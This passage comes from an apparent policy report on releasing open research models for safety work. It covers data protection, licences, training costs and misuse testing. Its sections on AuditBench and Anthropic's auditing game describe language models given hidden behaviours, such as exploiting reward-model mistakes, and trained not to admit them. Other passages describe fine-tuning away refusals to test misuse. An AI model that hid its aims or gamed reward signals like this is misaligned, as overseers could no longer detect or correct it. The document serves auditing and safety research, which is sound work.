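In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for claims that an AI model is anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators should judge each claim separately. The developer must show an "insignificant" likelihood both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model and that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to get it. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on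 key questions on personal data in AI models* stresses that the developer has to demonstrate this with evidence.

Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators also draw on older European guidance about anonymous datasets. Under that guidance, the test is whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. A model could therefore fail by revealing a patient's illness, even if it never repeats the wording of a document it was trained on.

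Public release makes the test harder to pass, because the developer has to consider all the means it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion contrasts a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, with an internal one that only employees can reach. The same checkpoint might be anonymous inside a company but count as personal data on a public website. The developer's evidence therefore has to come from extraction tests on the weights rather than on the filtered service.

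The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". A differential privacy guarantee like VaultGemma's would be strong evidence, though not for people who appear in many documents. For a model without such a guarantee, a regulator would have to decide whether, say, one successful extraction in a million attempts is rare enough. The answer probably depends on whether the records are newspaper bylines or medical notes.

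Failing the test doesn't rule out a release. A developer may rely on a legitimate interest, such as letting others check a safety claim, if the release is necessary for that purpose and people's rights don't outweigh it. Necessity is hard to show when the developer could instead give selected testers access on its own premises. A person may also ask the developer to erase her data. The developer can retrain or withdraw its own copy of the model, but not the copies other people have downloaded. Under the opinion, anyone deploying another company's model should also check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer obtained personal data unlawfully.

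European regulators initially disagreed about whether models store personal data. Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't, because they hold only tokens and the relationships between them. OpenAI made much the same argument about lyrics in Munich.

### Contracts for licensed data

A developer that buys access to data accepts the limits in the contract, even if copyright law would have allowed more. The public knows that many such contracts exist but little about what they permit. Reddit, for example, told investors in 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. It did not publish the clauses that would show whether a customer may distribute a model trained on the data.

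In November 2024, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, described an offer that the publisher HarperCollins had made to some of its authors. An AI company would get a three-year licence to train on their books, and its model could output no more than 200 consecutive words, or 5% of a book. A developer can enforce a limit like this by filtering output on its own servers, but not on copies that other people run once the weights are public. Publishing the weights could therefore break the contract even if the contract never mentions them.

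The terms for MIMIC, a collection of hospital notes, are a rare example that anyone can read. PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes the notes with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can download them. PhysioNet tells them to treat any model trained on the notes as sensitive, and to share it only through PhysioNet under the same agreement. A safety team using these notes could not put its checkpoint on an open website, but other approved researchers could still download and test it.

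For most commercial contracts, outsiders don't know whether weights count as a product the buyer may distribute, whether the buyer has to stop using a model when the licence ends, or whether the seller would consent to a research release. Confidentiality clauses may prevent a developer from publishing the contract, but they are less likely to prevent it from asking the seller for permission and reporting the answer, or from saying what share of the training data is restricted.

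### A base model that belongs to someone else

Many safety teams avoid a proprietary base model by starting from an open-weight one. They then have to follow its licence, and these licences vary considerably. An important term in all of them is "derivative", a model that the licence treats as made from the original. Fine-tuned weights are the obvious example, but some licences also include models trained on the original's outputs.

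Meta's Llama 3.3 is a common choice for this work. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* records that users must sign Meta's Community License Agreement to get the weights, and that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't recognise the licence. The agreement lets a team copy, modify and distribute the model for free and own the changes it makes, but it attaches conditions to distribution.

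Anyone who distributes Llama 3.3 or a derivative must include a copy of its license agreement and a file with Meta's copyright notice. They must also display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, in the documentation or somewhere similar. These tasks are small, but a team that uploads dozens of checkpoints has to remember them for each one.

If a team uses Llama 3.3 or its outputs to create, train or improve a model that it then distributes, the model's name must begin with "Llama". This rule applies even if the released model contains none of Meta's weights, for example when a team fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model on 5,000 refusals that Llama 3.3 wrote. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter and prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model.

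Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits harms such as weapons development and fraud, as well as intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 to test whether its refusals survive is very close to removing those measures. Researchers have published such tests on Llama models for years, and Meta would have little reason to stop them, but the policy has no explicit exception for research. A cautious team could ask Meta before releasing a checkpoint whose refusals it has deliberately removed.

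Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 3.3 came out need separate permission from Meta to use it, which Meta may refuse. A few of the largest technology companies therefore can't simply download a Llama-based research model to check a rival's claim, though the rule would not affect a university. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama 3.3 infringes the user's intellectual property loses the licence. Meta can also end the licence of any user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model.

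The licence covers only Meta's own rights. Meta describes the training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data", and the European Open Source AI Index found no further documentation, so a team can't tell whose text it would be passing on. Llama 3.3 70B is closely related to Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *Harry Potter*. If the Munich court is right, a team that uploads a full fine-tuned copy could be copying any books the model has memorised, even if Meta's licence allows the upload. Publishing only an adapter reduces this risk, because the adapter is small and users get the base model from Meta.

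Google released its Gemma models up to Gemma 3 under its own terms. These terms have no naming rule and no limit on large companies, but they require a team to pass Google's list of prohibited uses on to everyone who receives the model. They also define a derivative more broadly than most licences do, including a model trained on text from Gemma in order to perform similarly to Gemma. Google's terms can therefore apply to a model that contains none of Gemma's weights. Google switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, with Gemma 4 in April 2026.

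Apache 2.0 lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute the material for any purpose. A team that passes it on must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files it has changed. It may release its own changes under different terms. The licence also grants the right to use patents that cover the material, but anyone who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent loses that right. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models use this licence too.

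| | Llama 3.3 | Gemma up to version 3 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a derivative | Must begin with "Llama" | No rule | No rule, but no right to use the owner's trademarks |
| Notices | Agreement, notice file and "Built with Llama" | Terms, notice file and a mark on changed files | Licence, existing notices and a mark on changed files |
| Prohibited uses | Meta's policy | Google's policy, which the team must pass on | None in the licence |
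| Very large companies | Need Meta's permission | No limit | No limit |
| Model trained on outputs | Needs the "Llama" name if distributed | A derivative if meant to perform similarly | No restriction |

None of these licences prevents a safety team from publishing a fine-tuned checkpoint for ordinary research. A developer that built its checkpoint on Llama 3.3 and cites Meta's licence as the reason for withholding it should be able to name the clause that forbids release. Apache 2.0 is the simplest choice for a team starting a new project, but neither licence clears the rights in the training data.

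### Hosted fine-tuning

A team can also fine-tune a closed model through a service like OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Amazon has also offered this kind of hosted fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The customer pays for the training and then for each use, and gets a model name to use in API requests but cannot download the weights.

A customer who owns the training examples may still be unable to release the fine-tuned model, because the provider owns the base model and keeps all the weights, including any small adapter, on its servers. The fine-tuned model also lasts only as long as the provider supports its base. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, the versions that customers had fine-tuned stopped working too.

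A team that gets a safety result this way can publish the examples, the settings and the test. Other customers can then repeat the training while the provider still offers the base model, which is more than a closed production model usually allows. However, OpenAI screens uploaded examples for material that breaks its policies, so it might reject the hostile examples that a good robustness test needs.

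Some companies, such as Thinking Machines Lab with its Tinker service, host fine-tuning for open-weight models and let customers download the trained weights. Before paying for training, a team that expects to release its checkpoint should confirm that it can download the weights.

### Training text written by another model

Safety teams often use a language model to write training examples because it is faster and cheaper than hiring people. The companies that sell the strongest models restrict how customers may use the generated text. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use prohibited customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI." Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Both companies revise their terms, so a team should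 save the version in force when it generated the text.

OpenAI's business terms made an exception to their ban on using outputs to train competing models. Customers could use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models. A team could therefore have GPT-5 write examples of harmful requests and train a filter on them for its own use. If the team published the filter's weights, the exception would no longer apply, and the team would have to argue that the filter did not compete with OpenAI.

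Neither company's wording makes clear when a research model competes. The clauses could be read to cover only models meant to win customers from the provider, or almost any general-purpose chatbot. A 14-billion-parameter chat model trained to flatter its users doesn't threaten anyone's sales, but it answers questions, as ChatGPT does. The team may have no commercial aim, but somebody else could download the weights and build a product from them. The clauses were probably written to prevent large-scale distillation, but they contain no explicit exception for safety research.

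These restrictions come from a contract with the account holder, because both companies give customers whatever rights they themselves have in the outputs. If a customer breaks the contract, the provider can close the account and may sue. It has a much weaker claim against someone who finds the text in a public dataset and never accepted the terms. A model licence works differently. Everyone who receives Llama weights, for example, needs Meta's permission to copy them, and that permission comes with the licence.

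The simplest solution is to generate the text with an open-weight model licensed under Apache 2.0. This may lower the quality of the text, and an open model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to write the examples a safety team wants. If only a closed model is good enough, the team should get written permission before generating any text, because replacing it later would require retraining the model.

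### Clearing the rights in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how many permissions one set of models can involve. It contains 56 language models with deliberately implanted faults, released so that researchers could practise finding them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team implanted each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

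One method trains a model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. A version of Claude Sonnet, playing an invented assistant called "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", produced 3,000 of these conversations for each behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model's other behaviour normal. The other method trains the model on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 showing the behaviour. The researchers trained adapters on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and made further versions from Qwen 3 14B.

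They then had an automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did worse than this one. Researchers with the released weights can repeat all of this, including the plain-text tests, which most closed chat services don't allow.

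A team repeating the project would need to clear these layers:

| Layer | Where it comes from | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Main base model | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, from Meta | Llama name, notices and use policy |
| Smaller base model | Qwen 3 14B, from Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Conversations | A "helpful-only" Claude Sonnet | Anthropic's permission or its usual terms |
| Prompts for ordinary conversations | UltraChat, a public dataset | MIT licence, which asks only for a notice |
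| Invented documents | The model chosen to write them | That model's terms on outputs |
| Investigator | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's usual terms for whoever runs it |

Meta's rule means a team could not release the main models under the name PRISM-4 alone. The Qwen versions don't need the Llama name as long as no Llama model wrote any of their training text. Llama-written text is easy to overlook, because the training against confessions uses one model to produce confessions and another to rewrite them. A team would have to record which model did each job.

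UltraChat adds a less obvious dependency because its creators used OpenAI's models to generate the dialogues. They released the dataset under the MIT licence, a permissive licence similar in effect to Apache 2.0. OpenAI's terms bound the creators, but it is doubtful that they bind someone who later downloads the dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the AuditBench models to imitate only the assistant's side of each conversation, so the models did not learn to reproduce the UltraChat prompts, which were on the user's side. The terms covering the investigator don't affect the release of the weights, because the investigator wrote none of the training text.

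The conversations from Claude are the hardest layer for outsiders because they came from a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't offer such a model to ordinary customers. Of the eleven people who wrote *AuditBench*, five work at Anthropic and five took part in its fellowship programme. They could use the helpful-only model, and Anthropic could approve the release of both the trained models and the conversations, as it presumably did.

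An outside team with a normal Claude account would have neither advantage. The public version of Claude might refuse to play some of the roles, and the team would have to get Anthropic's approval or risk relying on a narrow reading of "competing". It could instead download the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Anthropic's clause restricts the use of its services, so it arguably doesn't cover text obtained elsewhere, but the team should still check the dataset's licence.

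An outside team could also use an open-weight model to write new conversations and train only the Qwen version, leaving Apache 2.0 as the main licence to follow. The resulting models might be easier or harder to audit than the originals. In the original study, the investigator's average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the targets. If the team got different results, it would have to find out whether the new text was the cause.

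## Estimate the cost of a separate research model

If a team can't release its safety checkpoint because of secrecy, private data or a licence, it can apply the same method to a research model that anyone may download. AuditBench did this by implanting hidden behaviours in Llama and Qwen models. The computing can cost from a few dollars to more than a billion, depending mainly on whether the team has to pretrain a model and how large that model is.

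### Four ways to get a releasable model

The cheapest option is usually to apply the safety method to someone else's open-weight model. The developer's architecture and training data stay private because the team never uses them. The base model's licence still applies, and the model may have memorised other people's text, as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter*. This option works only for methods that start from a finished model. A team that filters pretraining data can't use it, because the model has already learned whatever the filter was meant to keep out.

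A developer can instead build an open sibling, a new model that it trains much like its production model but intends to release from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes one, whose post-training was similar to that of the closed model o4-mini. The developer can leave secret components out of the architecture and private data out of the training set, and it doesn't need another company's licence. Outsiders can't tell how much private data OpenAI left out of gpt-oss.

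The third option is to pretrain a smaller model from scratch on data the team may release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether removing text related to biological threats from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. They copied the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, and trained on public datasets, so they had no trade secrets or customer data to protect. However, most of the text came from the web, and some of it presumably belongs to people who never agreed to its use. The main drawback is that a small model is much less capable than a production model.

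Finally, the developer can remove the private data from the weights of a retired production model. This needs no new pretraining, and the result stays very close to a model customers used. But unlearning often leaves the data recoverable, and the attack by Wu and colleagues is also possible if anyone saved token probabilities from the model's old API. If the developer instead retrains the model without the private data, it loses most of the savings.

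| Option | Secret architecture | Private training data | Rights | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's open-weight model | No longer a problem | The developer's own data is safe | The base model's licence applies | Usually low |
| Open sibling | No longer a problem if the developer uses published parts | No longer a problem if the developer leaves it out | No outside licence, but copyright in the training text remains | Often millions of dollars |
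| Smaller model from scratch | No longer a problem | No longer a problem | Simple only if the team has cleared its sources | Tens of thousands of dollars or more |
| Retired production model | Less serious if no current product shares the design | Hard to remove and hard to prove gone | Data contracts and copyright still apply | Low, unless the developer has to retrain it |

### How to estimate the cost of training

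A standard rule gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. To make its prediction for each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the parameters used for each token.

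O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text. They then used another 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" phase, which had a larger share of scientific text and worked examples. For one model, the rule gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (550 \times 10^9) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. Nvidia's H100, the GPU most often used in these estimates, can in theory do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in the usual number format. In practice, it spends much of its time moving data, so $4 \times 10^{14}$ is a reasonable planning figure. At that speed, the run takes about 57 million seconds on one GPU, or 16,000 GPU-hours.

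O'Brien and colleagues report almost the same figure, 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s. The match is partly luck, because two differences from the estimate nearly cancelled out. Their training took about $8.32ND$ operations, more than the rule predicts, largely because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. But their GPUs ran faster than the planning figure, at $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

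The hourly price of an H100 depends on the seller and the contract. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) reports that Amazon charged $6.88 on demand in one US region. In August, World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cited Silicon Data figures that put the market average near $3, up from just under $2 at the start of the year. A budget set in January could therefore have been a third too low by the summer.

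At $4.50 an hour, one of these 6.9-billion-parameter models costs about $70,000 to train. Many AI companies pay one engineer more than that in a year, so for a model of this size the staff may well cost more than the computing.

A useful experiment needs at least two models, a safe version and an ordinary one to compare it with. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models. Judging by their list, they did four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens each, with a different filter setting for each run, and eight annealing runs that branched off from those. They made the remaining models by adding further safeguards to finished ones. The twelve runs used about 2.4 trillion tokens. At the reported speed, that takes about 68,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $300,000, excluding failed runs and evaluation.

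Filtering the data also costs more than the number of operations suggests. Building and running the most thorough filter added only 0.83% to the operations needed for training, but a full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU-hours needed to train one model. The operation count excludes CPU work, such as searching each document for forbidden terms, and a team that rents GPUs pays for them even when they are idle.

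A team can save most of this money if its method affects only the end of training. It could start from one of the checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues saved after 500 billion tokens and repeat only the annealing, which takes about 1,400 GPU-hours and costs about $6,400. Other developers also publish intermediate checkpoints for this kind of work. In November 2026 the non-profit Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers can continue from any checkpoint with a different training recipe.

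### What it would cost to retrain a frontier model

Training a separate research model at the scale of the largest models would cost far more. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training a single model was about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly 22,000 times as many as for the 6.9-billion-parameter model above. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second per GPU, that takes about 350 million GPU-hours, or almost five months on 100,000 GPUs, and costs about $1.6 billion at $4.50 per GPU-hour. A company that owns its GPUs or rents them on long contracts would pay less, but would still give up months of work on its next product.

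This figure applies only if the developer has to pretrain the frontier model again on clean data. That could happen if the safety method is itself a data filter, or if the weights contain private text that the developer can't remove any other way. Most safety training starts from a finished model and costs far less.

Pretraining and full fine-tuning use the same parameters, so by this rule their costs are roughly proportional to their numbers of tokens. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and then did safety training on one billion, the safety training would take 1/15,000 of the computing used for pretraining. For the frontier model above, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours, or just over $100,000.

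Many safety experiments use much less text than that. AuditBench fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 6,000 conversations for each hidden behaviour. If each conversation had 1,000 tokens, the rule gives $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or less than two GPU-hours. Loading the model and waiting for data would add time, but each training run would still be cheap.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per example because the model has to generate answers before the training program can score them. Even so, LMSYS (2026) used it to train an adapter for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in 12 hours. The run raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. If the run had used 500 GPUs, it would have taken 6,000 GPU-hours, well under half of what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one small model. The run trained mathematical skill, but a team could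 train a safety adapter in much the same way.

If a developer has already made a production model robust by fine-tuning it, the developer can't cite the cost of pretraining as a reason not to repeat the method on an open-weight model. That cost is a much better reason when the method requires changing the pretraining data.

### What recent open models cost

An open sibling costs far less than a frontier model but far more than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, and gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth as many. Renting that computing time in October 2026, at $4.50 an hour, would cost about $9.5 million for gpt-oss-120b and a little under $1 million for gpt-oss-20b. These figures are not what OpenAI paid.

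Costs are easier to break down when developers also publish their data and code. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters, uses 23.6 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The rule gives about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 1.5 million GPU-hours. Training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text would add about an eighth.

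| Model | GPU-hours | Source of the figure | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B | 15,632 | Reported | $47,000 | $70,000 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 18,500 | Rule | $55,000 | $83,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Just over 210,000 | Reported | $630,000 | $950,000 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 640,000 | Rule | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 1.5 million | Rule | $4.5 million | $6.7 million |
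| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | Reported | $6.3 million | $9.5 million |
| Frontier model of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations | 350 million | Rule | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

K2-Horizon 7B is almost the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* model but costs about 40 times as much to train, because the K2 Team used 22 trillion tokens instead of 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues trained until an unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on a test of biological knowledge, where guessing would give a quarter, and spent the rest of their computing budget on comparing filters. This was sensible for their experiment, since they were not trying to compete with the best models of that size, but a team that wants its research model to behave more like a current product has to pay for training on many more tokens.

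The figures from the rule may be too low for models with experts. If each of OpenAI's GPUs had run at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, 2.1 million GPU-hours could have trained gpt-oss-120b on about 98 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on. Probably either the GPUs ran more slowly, because models with experts spend extra time sending tokens between machines, or the total includes later stages of training. If the K2 Team's GPUs were equally slow, the 375-billion-parameter model cost considerably more than the table shows.

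None of these figures covers the experiments that come before the main run. The K2 Team, for example, trained small models to choose its learning rates and data mixture. A company building an open sibling can reuse much of what it learned from its production model, so it may need fewer of these experiments than a new team would.

### Engineering before a release

Some of the work depends little on the model's size. A company's training software typically saves a checkpoint in its own format and splits it across many machines. The team has to join the pieces, convert them to a public format and write code that runs the model in ordinary software. It should then give both versions the same prompts and check that they produce the same probabilities, since a small conversion mistake could weaken the model's refusals.

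An unusual architecture makes this work harder. The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed a new kind of attention for Kimi K3, and the standard way of reusing earlier computations did not suit it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company wrote a replacement for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. Moonshot launched its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. At the launch, it said it was still settling technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers.

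The prompt format needs similar care. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on conversations in a format called harmony, which marks who wrote each message and separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. With a different format, the model may behave differently, and a tester may wrongly conclude that a safety method failed. OpenAI therefore published programs that produce the correct format, sample code for running the models on two kinds of hardware, and example tools. It also worked with more than a dozen hosting services and software projects before the launch.

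Outsiders also need the training software to repeat the training. If it depends on a company's private systems, the team has to release those systems or rewrite the method for public ones. The K2 Team published 17 code repositories, including its main training program and its reinforcement learning software. Moonshot released three pieces of its training infrastructure with Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using GPT-NeoX, a public training library, from the start.

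Compressing a model's weights makes it faster to download and cheaper to run. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits during training, which would make gpt-oss-120b about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI reduced most of the parameters to 4.25 bits each, which brought the file down to about 65 gigabytes. Compression changes the weights slightly, so it could also change a safety result. OpenAI dealt with this by compressing the weights before the final stages of training, so the model learned to work with them. A team that compresses its model after safety training has to repeat its safety measurements on the compressed version.

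A team that releases more has to write more documentation. A single checkpoint needs a model card that describes its training, prompt format, test results and known weaknesses. The K2-Horizon release has 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, so outsiders also need to know which stage of training each checkpoint came from and what each dataset contains.

Lawyers have to review the same layers as in AuditBench, from the base model to each set of training examples. Those examples can include a lot of generated text. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data. It released its models and most of its datasets under Apache 2.0, and the web dataset under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source.

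### Testing for misuse

Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out what people could do with it after they remove its safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI first tested the ordinary version of the larger model under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating dangerous abilities. This version did not reach the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement.

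To imitate an attacker, OpenAI then fine-tuned one copy of the model on specialised biology data and another on cybersecurity data until neither refused requests in its field. The biology tests included long written questions, virology problems, laboratory procedures and practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks. The cybersecurity tests included hacking puzzles and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach the High level.

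OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people much more biological capability than existing open models already did. On most of the tests, at least one of those models came close to the deliberately altered gpt-oss without similar fine-tuning. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the fine-tuning method. OpenAI followed many of their recommendations and listed the ones it rejected. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems after the release.

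Most research teams could not repeat all of this, because OpenAI had its own advanced training software, specialised data and experts who could judge the answers. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having tried hard enough, since a better attack might have produced a more dangerous model. Outside review makes a weak attempt less likely, but it can't rule out attacks that nobody has thought of.

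Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models the company released that year. The company's own staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, for ordinary misuse, and for their responses to harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. In the last test, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one that looked similar, to check whether the models refused too much as well as too little.

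Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or behave differently when it recognised a test. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

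Both companies therefore compared their models with what people could already download. This makes testing easier for a safety team with a modest research model, because a model clearly weaker than existing ones is unlikely to give attackers much that is new. But the comparison permits more dangerous releases as open models improve, even if the world is no better prepared for them. Thinking Machines says that passing this comparison is not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs or ease of customisation could make a harmful ability easier to use.

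A safety team can often reuse the experiment behind its result to test what an attacker could achieve after the release. To support a claim that a model withstands retraining, for example, the team already has to retrain it on harmful material. This takes little computing for a small model. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which by the rule takes about nine GPU-hours per attack. Finding suitable experts and handling the dangerous material safely will probably cost much more than the computing.

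### What it costs to use the released model

Outsiders must also be able to afford the checks. A 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The compressed gpt-oss-120b also fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes. At $4.50 an hour, renting one H100 for a week costs a university group $756.

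The largest open-weight models are much harder to use. Moonshot AI confirms that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights need at least

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 = 1.4 \times 10^{12}$$

bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. That would fill 17.5 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so a tester needs at least eighteen. The real minimum is a little higher, because Moonshot's format is the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter once the scaling factors are included. At that rate, the weights take about 1.49 terabytes and need nineteen GPUs.

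The GPUs also need memory to hold the conversation, which can be up to a million tokens long for Kimi K3. Amazon rents H100s in machines of eight, so a tester would need at least three machines, which together cost about $165 an hour. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run the model efficiently. At $4.50 an hour each, 64 H100s cost $288 an hour, or about $48,000 for a week.

Further training takes even more memory. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 terabytes for fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, which is about eight bytes per parameter. At the same rate, Kimi K3 would need over 22 terabytes, or about 280 H100s. Training only an adapter needs much less, because most of the extra memory is used for the parameters being changed.

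Researchers who only want to send prompts can use Moonshot's API, which costs $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output, but they then face the same limits as with a closed model. A team choosing a research model should therefore decide which tests it wants outsiders to repeat and estimate what outsiders would have to spend on them. If the main evidence comes from retraining, many more groups could check it on a model that fits on one GPU than on one that needs hundreds.

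## Check whether the research model supports the original claim

Outsiders can test a research model in full, but it is a different model from the one in the developer's paper. Whether their results support the paper depends on what the paper claimed.

A claim may be about a method, for example that a certain kind of training makes models harder to attack, or about a system, for example that the assistant a bank's customers use today withstands certain attacks. Suppose a developer reports that its method cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 2% on its production model and from 55% to 5% on a research model. Outsiders can confirm the research model's result, which is good evidence that the method works on more than one model, but they still have to trust the developer about the 2%. The method may suit one base model better than the other, or a later update may have weakened its effect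 in production. The product could also be safer than the research model because it has filters around it.

A failure on the research model is just as hard to interpret, because the method may depend on abilities that a smaller model lacks and could still work in production.

### The auditing game on a second model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden aim and four other teams tried to discover it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as preferring any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents describing these mistakes and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the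 other five as well. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the idea that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired the general aim of getting high scores. They also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. All three had a sample of the training data, and their breakthrough came when they found the documents about reward models in it. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams.

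Outsiders could not examine the altered Haiku, because its weights are closed. In December 2025, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog offered a substitute. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model with its data. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study it.)

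Sheshadri and colleagues reused the documents but changed the training that followed. The original researchers had fine-tuned Haiku on example answers and then used reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced both steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), because reinforcement learning can need complex infrastructure that open-source software supports poorly. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer was the one that exploited more of the invented mistakes.

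The main result carried over to the Llama model, which also exploited mistakes that the researchers had left out of this training. However, two auditing techniques stopped working. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In third-person sampling, it completes a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. These techniques revealed information about the reward-model mistakes in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but both rates were close to zero on the Llama model.

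Chance could explain the first of these differences. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times. If user persona sampling still worked 1.2% of the time, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

$$0.988^{100} \approx 0.30$$

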